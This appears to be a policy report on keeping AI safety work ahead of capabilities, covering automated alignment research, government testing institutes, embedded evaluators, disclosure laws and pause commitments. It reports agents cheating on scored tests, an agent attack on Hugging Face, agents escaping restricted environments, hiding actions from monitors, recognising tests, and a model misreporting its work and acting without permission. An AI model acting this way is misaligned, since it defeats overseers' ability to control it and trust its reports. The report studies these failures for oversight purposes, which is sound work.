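A model that improved from 60% to 80% had therefore closed half of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests of each fault by taking the geometric mean, which is higher when improvement is spread evenly across the tests. Fractions of 0.8 and 0.2, for example, give 0.4 rather than the ordinary average of 0.5, and a method that brought no improvement on one test scored zero overall. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

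The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten faults. The leading method for each fault also improved performance on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In longer simulated conversations, these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others, so the results depended on people choosing a varied set of tests.

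For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human idea. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The automated result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Chen and colleagues see the study as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

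An agent still cost far less to run than a human researcher, at about $4 an hour compared with $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than one researcher for eight hours, though this excludes the cost of the chips used for training. Anthropic has an interest in showing that its model is useful for safety, but the code is public and others can repeat the experiment.

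### Whether automated labour lets safety keep pace

Automated researchers could ease the shortage of experienced people. A company can start thousands of copies of an agent without training each one for years, and every improvement in AI models makes the copies better at their work. In the earlier example, extra labour could not shorten two of the six years of safety work. With a hundred times as much labour, the other four years of work would take about five months. The whole programme would then finish in 2.4 years, within the three-year deadline that hiring alone could not realistically meet.

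But the three-year deadline may get shorter, because the same agents can speed up capability research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into research and engineering, which includes writing code and supervising training. Safety work needs many of the same skills. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

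If automation doubled the speed of both fields, the six years of safety work would take three, but the dangerous systems would arrive in eighteen months. Safety research would finish in time only if it sped up at least twice as much as capability research. This is the main argument for reserving AI labour as well as chips. Anthropic's figures suggest that its AI labour is weighted slightly towards safety, which received about 12% of the compute for AI-driven research, twice its share of all research compute.

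Automation may also favour capability research because its results are easier to score. An agent can try hundreds of ways to make a model faster or better at programming, then use a test to pick the best one. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which good tests already existed. They contrast these with harder problems, such as supervising a system whose work people cannot judge, or finding information that a model has learned but leaves out of its answers. Agents' success in fixing the faults is weak evidence that they can solve these harder problems.

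### Checking the work of automated researchers

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) examines a plan in which people and one generation of AI agents work out how to align the next. The agents might sabotage the research because they are misaligned. They might also fail to find a solution, in which case people would know that they had failed. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, that honest agents produce convincing research with systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. People would then build the next generation wrongly believing that it was safe.

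This argument does not contradict Anthropic's results. Chen and colleagues used fixed tests so that the outcome would not depend on human judgement, but much alignment research consists of vaguer tasks that are hard to supervise. One such task is deciding whether a set of tests covers the dangers that matter, and people still made that decision in their study.

Sabotage is harder to rule out than honest error. Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 records of their agents' work and excluded the 2.4% in which they detected cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a step that broke the rules. The rate is encouragingly low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught. The agents and the monitor that approved their code also ran on the same model, so both could miss the same problems.

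The risks grow if each generation of AI models helps to build the next. According to The Decoder, Anthropic warns that rare faults could compound under full recursive self-improvement, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lost control. As a precaution, Lifland and colleagues propose a waiting period before new models can assist with AI research, so that only older, better-understood models do so.

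People would still have to check results that no fixed test can settle. Chen and colleagues say their agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by rerunning each one, so they required a readable paper for every method. If checking remains slow, adding agents will mostly lengthen the queue of unchecked results. Some of the reserved compute, and much of the human effort it frees, would therefore have to go into verification.

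## Public institutions that can check what companies know

Requiring companies to reserve compute for safety research works only if someone outside the companies can check that they comply, and most other remedies have the same weakness. A government that wants safeguards to be ready before a dangerous system runs also has to estimate when each will happen. Only the companies see their newest models, training methods and incidents early enough to estimate those dates well.

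### What outsiders cannot see

Companies used to publish more. Fist and colleagues point out that in 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of GPT-3, one of its early language models, in detail. They found that as of August 2026 no law required companies to disclose most of what outsiders would need to know about automated AI research, such as how much of it a company has automated and what has gone wrong.

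Some companies disclose a good deal anyway. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says that Anthropic's August 2026 report revealed alarming information it could have withheld. His favourable view assumes that the company did not leave out the worst without saying so, and readers cannot check that assumption.

On 21 July, about a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Other incidents at the company came to light more slowly. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. He says in his complaint that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*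 (2026). The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. OpenAI told CBS News that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that it has been open about its own investigation (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

Outsiders also don't know how many tests OpenAI ran, and only the company can tell them. If it ran 1,000 comparable tests, it lost control in 8% of them, but if it ran 100,000, the rate was 0.08%.

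### How a government testing body works

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test frontier models for their governments. Their work starts with a voluntary access agreement with the company. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI promised CAISI's predecessor early access to its next frontier model, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

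The company then provides one or more "checkpoints" (copies of the model saved during development), often including the version it intends to release. Testers try to make the model do dangerous things, such as break into a computer system, and look for ways around its safeguards. They tell the company what they find so it can fix faults before release. Some findings later appear in the model's "system card", where the developer describes its tests, and the institute sometimes publishes its own report.

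OpenAI described part of this process in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It said it worked with government institutes and several private testers, gave outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates, and reported their findings in system cards "where possible and relevant". The company therefore decides whether to give testers access, and it writes the document where most readers will see the results.

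Testing can cause incidents. Testers sometimes weaken a model's safeguards to measure the worst it could do. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests run by two outside partners. A public testing body therefore needs secure computer systems as well as skilled testers, and both are expensive.

### AISI and CAISI compared

An opinion piece in Mint puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million, or about $87 million at $1.32 to the pound. CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That makes AISI's budget nearly nine times CAISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the budget ratio at almost six and the staff ratio at more than three. The two budget ratios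 may include different years or sources of money, but by either one, the United States has a much smaller testing body than the UK, even though it has most of the leading AI companies.

Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that CAISI could use more money because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. If an experienced safety researcher costs a frontier company $1 million a year, as assumed earlier, CAISI's whole budget would pay for ten of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish CAISI in law, thinks it will eventually need about $100 million a year, though his bill provides $20 million.

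Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or to act on a finding. According to Transformer, AISI has more influence within its government than CAISI has within its own. AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. CAISI apparently tested one of Anthropic's newest models a few days before the US government imposed export controls on the company's Mythos and Fable models, but the test results seem to have had little effect on the decision.

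Transformer also notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests the better-funded institute is more useful, but CAISI may have reported its findings privately.

Both institutes have survived a change of government. A Conservative government founded AISI in 2023, and its Labour successor kept it but changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". The Biden administration created the American institute the same year. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, also dropping "Safety", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* recounts.

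CAISI's position has been less secure since then. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June, Transformer reports, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, though the testing continued.

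The House science committee approved Obernolte's bill in the same month (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but an administration could still dismiss the centre's head or withhold its reports unless Congress added separate protections against both.

### The model of the bank inspector

A tester who receives a nearly finished model for a few weeks learns little about how the company trained it or what went wrong during training. Embedded evaluators work inside the company to learn more. Anthropic compares them to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An inspector who reads internal records and questions staff throughout the year is harder to mislead than one who visits once.

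Bank inspectors have two advantages that embedded evaluators lack. A bank can't choose its inspectors or refuse to admit them, whereas AI companies choose their evaluators and have admitted them voluntarily. The bank's regulator can also order it to change its practices.

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators employee-like access in September 2026, Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people familiar with the talks quoted by Reuters in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. One idea under discussion was for company employees to watch evaluators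 work.

Anthropic said this was not an accurate account of all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

### What Anthropic has allowed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, had company computers, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of Anthropic's models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the withheld information.

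This is close to what Amodei promised, but keeping the models' design secret could make their safety harder to evaluate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly has a design that improves performance but makes its reasoning harder for people to follow. An evaluator who could not learn about such a design might have trouble judging how far to trust the company's monitoring.

METR is also the only evaluator to have this much access so far. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review.

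Six evaluators may be too few to assess the risks of Anthropic's AI. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that large banks get teams of inspectors. He still welcomes the scheme as a pilot. By the March 2026 count, Anthropic had 119 safety staff, so each evaluator has to follow the work of about 20 people. Anthropic called the count of 119 much too low.

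### What OpenAI has allowed

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, the day California sued it. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House accord on AI, which it signed in September. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and on Mother Jones's *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

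| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
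| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | About six weeks at first; no publishing of results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms show both the strengths and the weaknesses of the scheme. Apollo will publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

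Mowshowitz thinks these four evaluators are good choices and their work is worthwhile, but he says their access is nothing like an employee's. They cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones adds that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of a team. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so the magazine is not neutral, but the published terms support its main complaint.

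OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company promises "deep access" to internal models and systems and says longer engagements will follow. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. The September pledge was for continuing, employee-like access. By November, OpenAI had delivered a set of useful but limited studies.

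### Redactions and revisions

Even an evaluator who sees everything may be unable to publish it, because companies treat some of the evidence about risk as trade secrets. For instance, a training method might explain both why a model performs well and why it cheats.

Evaluators who redact a report can state whether what they removed matters to its conclusions. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR says it removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know what kind of information is missing.

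METR (2026) also published two reviews of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. The first assessed the text as METR received it, and the second took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make. Readers can compare the two to see what outside criticism achieved. If METR had published only the second, Anthropic's original version might have looked better than it was.

According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters story, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the final report on the Hugging Face attack and removed non-public information. The researchers said the report kept its main conclusions. More than 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators from company retaliation.

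### What the law makes companies report

Disclosure laws would require companies to share some information with outsiders. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law regulating frontier developers. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally. They must also report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger.

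The law defines an incident narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, an incident qualifies mainly when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so the law might not have required OpenAI to report it.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, places similar duties on large developers but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

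Two bills in Congress would extend reporting nationally. Fist and colleagues explain that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, also has a 72-hour deadline and would require developers to say whether an incident involved a model in internal use. Developers would also send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover models that a company never releases. Among other triggers, it would require a report when a model shows, without prompting, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The government would then learn of that ability before any accident.

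A company can obey such laws without revealing much. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 but follows a separate policy in practice. He thinks a determined company could probably game any risk report that lawmakers specify. Amodei therefore wants federal law to require independent audits and embedded evaluators as well as risk reports. Auditors could compare what a company reports with what it does, though someone would still have to decide who appoints them.

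The lawsuit in California shows that states can also use older laws to get information. Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and the state is suing under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The penalties it seeks are small, at $2,500 per violation per defendant. Eighty violations by one defendant would come to $200,000, although a court could count violations differently. An order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests its models, or to give up profits, would matter much more.

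### Employees who talk to outsiders

Employees often know about a problem before any evaluator does, but OpenAI's contracts used to discourage staff from talking about problems. According to The Decoder, the company removed clauses in May 2024 that had required staff to stay silent and had allowed it to revoke stock options it had already granted.

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him that it dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). According to a Wall Street Journal report, the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to another outside researcher, partly through disappearing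 messages (summarised in The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The three researchers deny breaking any rules.

In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI says the three researchers it fired violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the evidence. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious with evaluators, since they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR as freely as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

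SB 53 forbids a company to punish an employee who works on serious safety risks for reporting a substantial danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR, so it might not protect an employee who tells them something the company objects to. A broader law could protect disclosures to approved evaluators and still let companies punish employees who sell secrets to competitors.

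### When a finding changes nothing

An evaluator with good access can still miss a serious fault. The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days on site and so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents. It considered their judgement significantly worse than human researchers' judgement. Apollo Research (2026) warns that models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently, and that more capable models will probably hide this better.

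An evaluator that finds a fault can publish it, which may embarrass the company, alert its insurer or help a prosecutor. But neither METR nor AISI can order a company to delay a model. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act lets regulators restrict a dangerous model or withdraw it from the market.

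## Rules that hold back training or release until safeguards are shown

An evaluator's finding would matter more if company policy or the law already specified what must happen next. Conditional rules, also called if-then commitments, are meant to do this. Under such a rule, if a model has a certain dangerous ability, its developer may not continue training or release it until certain safeguards are in place.

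### How a conditional rule works

These rules set a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. One example is the ability to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. The developer tests its models for that ability during training and before release. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer checks whether the required safeguards are in place, such as protection against theft of the model and monitoring that can stop an agent. If one is missing, the developer pauses training or release until it is ready.

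The rule needs no calendar. As before, *T* is when the dangerous ability would otherwise arrive and *S* is when its safeguards are ready, so

$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\; S - T).$$

In the earlier example, the rule would hold the ability back from 2031 to 2036. If safeguards were ready in 2030, the rule would cause no delay. Nobody has to predict when the ability or the safeguards will arrive. The rule also gives a developer that wants to continue a commercial reason to pay for the missing safety research, provided its rivals face the same rule.

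The threshold has to be lower than the level that is actually dangerous, because ability grows between tests and a test may not reveal all of it. Let *D* be the dangerous level, *g* the factor by which ability can grow between two tests, and *u* the factor by which a test may understate it. The threshold *L* should then satisfy

$$L \le \frac{D}{g\,u}.$$

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months and the developer tests every two months, that length grows by a factor *g* of about 1.4 between tests. If a test might reveal only half of the model's real ability, *u* is 2, and the threshold should be about 14 hours. If people trust the tests less, *u* is larger and the threshold has to be lower.

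### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorts models into AI safety levels, with stronger safeguards required at higher levels. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers organisation that covers AI risk, compares these to the biosafety levels that determine which laboratories may handle Ebola. Anthropic pledged to pause training if it could not meet the requirements for the next level. Other companies later adopted similar policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three such policies and finds that they set conditions for halting both development and deployment.

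By May 2025 Anthropic's policy also covered models that might pursue goals of their own. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, Anthropic would have to identify the most immediate risks from such models and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases would go to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors.

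Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the original pledge and relies on published plans for safety work and regular risk reports. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei has since written that the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may seldom have to pause. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts this behaviour, since a leader with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it.

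### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a forum summary. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

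Each kind of ability has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have them during development, even if it never plans a release. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders.

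The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective. 80,000 Hours omits these conditions when it paraphrases the clause as permission to cut corners because somebody else has. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If several companies had such a clause, each could lower its standards a little in response to the others.

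### What the companies did in 2026

In 2026 both companies held back planned work. The table covers four of these decisions. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data, and reinforcement learning is a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release |
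| OpenAI's September pause | A research model gained limited internet access | 11 days, until 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Permanent for this version | The release; OpenAI hopes to reuse the underlying model |
| Anthropic's delay | A decision to raise its security and alignment standards | At least six weeks, from November to January | Pretraining of its next frontier model |

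No regulator ordered any of these steps. Each company decided for itself when to stop, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume.

The August pause was the clearest test of a capability threshold. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and promised to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes this as a requirement of the framework. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company was isolating its research systems more strictly and monitoring more of its training. If the monitoring flags a likely serious breach and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds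 about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

This partial halt was a real sacrifice, but smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. OpenAI did not formally rate Astra Critical until 1 September, two days before it began releasing the model. Whether OpenAI followed its own rule therefore depends on whether "cannot rule out" should have counted as crossing the threshold. The formula shows why a cautious rule would treat doubt as a crossing.

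### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI argued in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet the framework. It did not invoke the clause about rivals to justify the release. It cited tests in which people tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, where Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol took that chance in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

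The model refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, so about one in twelve got past the model itself. OpenAI therefore added separate programs that look for misuse and limited who could use the strongest functions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also block legitimate work.

Astra may well be better behaved than Sol, but its perfect score on the temptation test is weak evidence of that, because it may have recognised the test. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers found that Astra could tell it was being tested about half the time, and OpenAI released it even though they said they could not determine whether it was safe.

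Whether the testers' uncertainty should have delayed the release therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. It should have if the developer has to show that the model is safe, but it is no obstacle if the developer may proceed unless somebody shows that the model is dangerous.

### Decisions that no threshold required

OpenAI's next pause came after an agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to query a public chatbot. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mistakes in OpenAI's own set-up, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training without live internet access. Meanwhile, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation,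 had found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired the faults that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not checked the repairs.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model from those in the September pause. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for the cancellation and for being open about it. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been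 good for users. If so, cancelling the release served both safety and OpenAI's commercial interest, and the case is little evidence of what OpenAI would do if the two conflicted.

Anthropic's delay is the only one of the four that a company announced without citing an incident or a disappointing test. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei admits they will make up some of the lost time. He says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. The company also paused general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

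*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary from Tech Trenches, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot check when training starts. It also notes that Anthropic had already used its share prospectus on 26 October to disclose a delay of more than a month. A false statement in the prospectus would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably genuine. However, Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough.

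These cases show that companies do sometimes stop, but that the formal rules had little influence on their decisions. Only the August pause involved a capability threshold. The other decisions came from incidents, poor test results or the company's own judgement. The known pauses lasted weeks, so they don't show whether a company would stop for a year if the safeguard it needed did not exist.

### Safety cases

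A safety case is meant to explain why the tests a system has passed are enough, which a list of those tests does not do. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends it to decisions about whether to develop a model in the first place.

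The argument starts from a main claim, such as "this training run will not lead to an undetected attack on an outside computer". The developer divides this claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. Suppose the model tries to escape in 1% of runs, the barriers fail in 1% of those attempts, and the monitoring misses 1% of the escapes. If the failures are independent, one run in a million ends in an undetected escape.

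A reviewer would question whether the barriers and the monitor fail independently. A model clever enough to get past the barriers may also be good at deceiving the monitor. If the monitor misses half of the successful escapes, the risk rises fiftyfold, to one run in 20,000. Safeguards did fail together in the attack on Hugging Face. Writing the argument down lets reviewers see and challenge such an assumption.

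On 29 September 2026, the day after news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published guidelines for building such a case for reinforcement learning. They cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should stop rewarding models for cheating, track whether models recognise tests, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. They should also set levels of test recognition at which training must not continue.

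OpenAI had called safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the guidelines did not cover the use of models after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) went further on 18 November, stating that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. But the company still reviews itself, and it says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with oversight by a board committee. Mowshowitz thinks full implementation would greatly improve on current practice, but he isn't sure it would be enough.

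### What Europe can already enforce

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these duties law. It has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

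The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, demand documents, evaluate the model and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

But developers don't need the Commission's permission before they release a model, so it is still largely up to the regulator to notice a problem and act. The accompanying Code of Practice comes closer to a conditional rule. Companies that sign it agree to decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and not to proceed if they aren't. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how it meets the Code and California's law. It covers models OpenAI has released, but covers internal ones only in some cases, mainly where a model might get around human oversight. Much of what happened in the training pauses would therefore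 still be left to the company.

### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei proposed a stronger American version in June 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Any model above a set amount of computing power would need independent testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse the model's release.

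A public agency or government-licensed private organisations could do the testing. Amodei would limit the power to block releases to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism. He says he did not support such rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and legislators might have imposed useless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said in June that the plan went far beyond anything being seriously considered in Washington.

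A rule about release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack, so the problem was that those safeguards did not cover the models being tested. Amodei's November proposals address part of this problem. UA.News reports that they would require companies to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally, and before selling it. He also proposes an industry-wide speed limit on automated AI research.

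### Can anyone draw the line clearly?

Some thresholds are fairly concrete, such as whether a model can find unknown flaws in software that billions of people use. Astra could do this. OpenAI's cyber threshold is less concrete because it refers to "many" hardened systems, and people can disagree about how many that is.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement looks more exact. A model reaches it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining this for several months. But if "several" means three, the company would have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before this measure confirmed the crossing. OpenAI also lists an earlier but much vaguer warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

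OpenAI has suggested a common scale. On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed that developers agree on shared thresholds and demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each one, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would depend on whether people can reliably monitor a model. To place models on the scale, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

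$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Here *N* is the number of pieces of text and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4.

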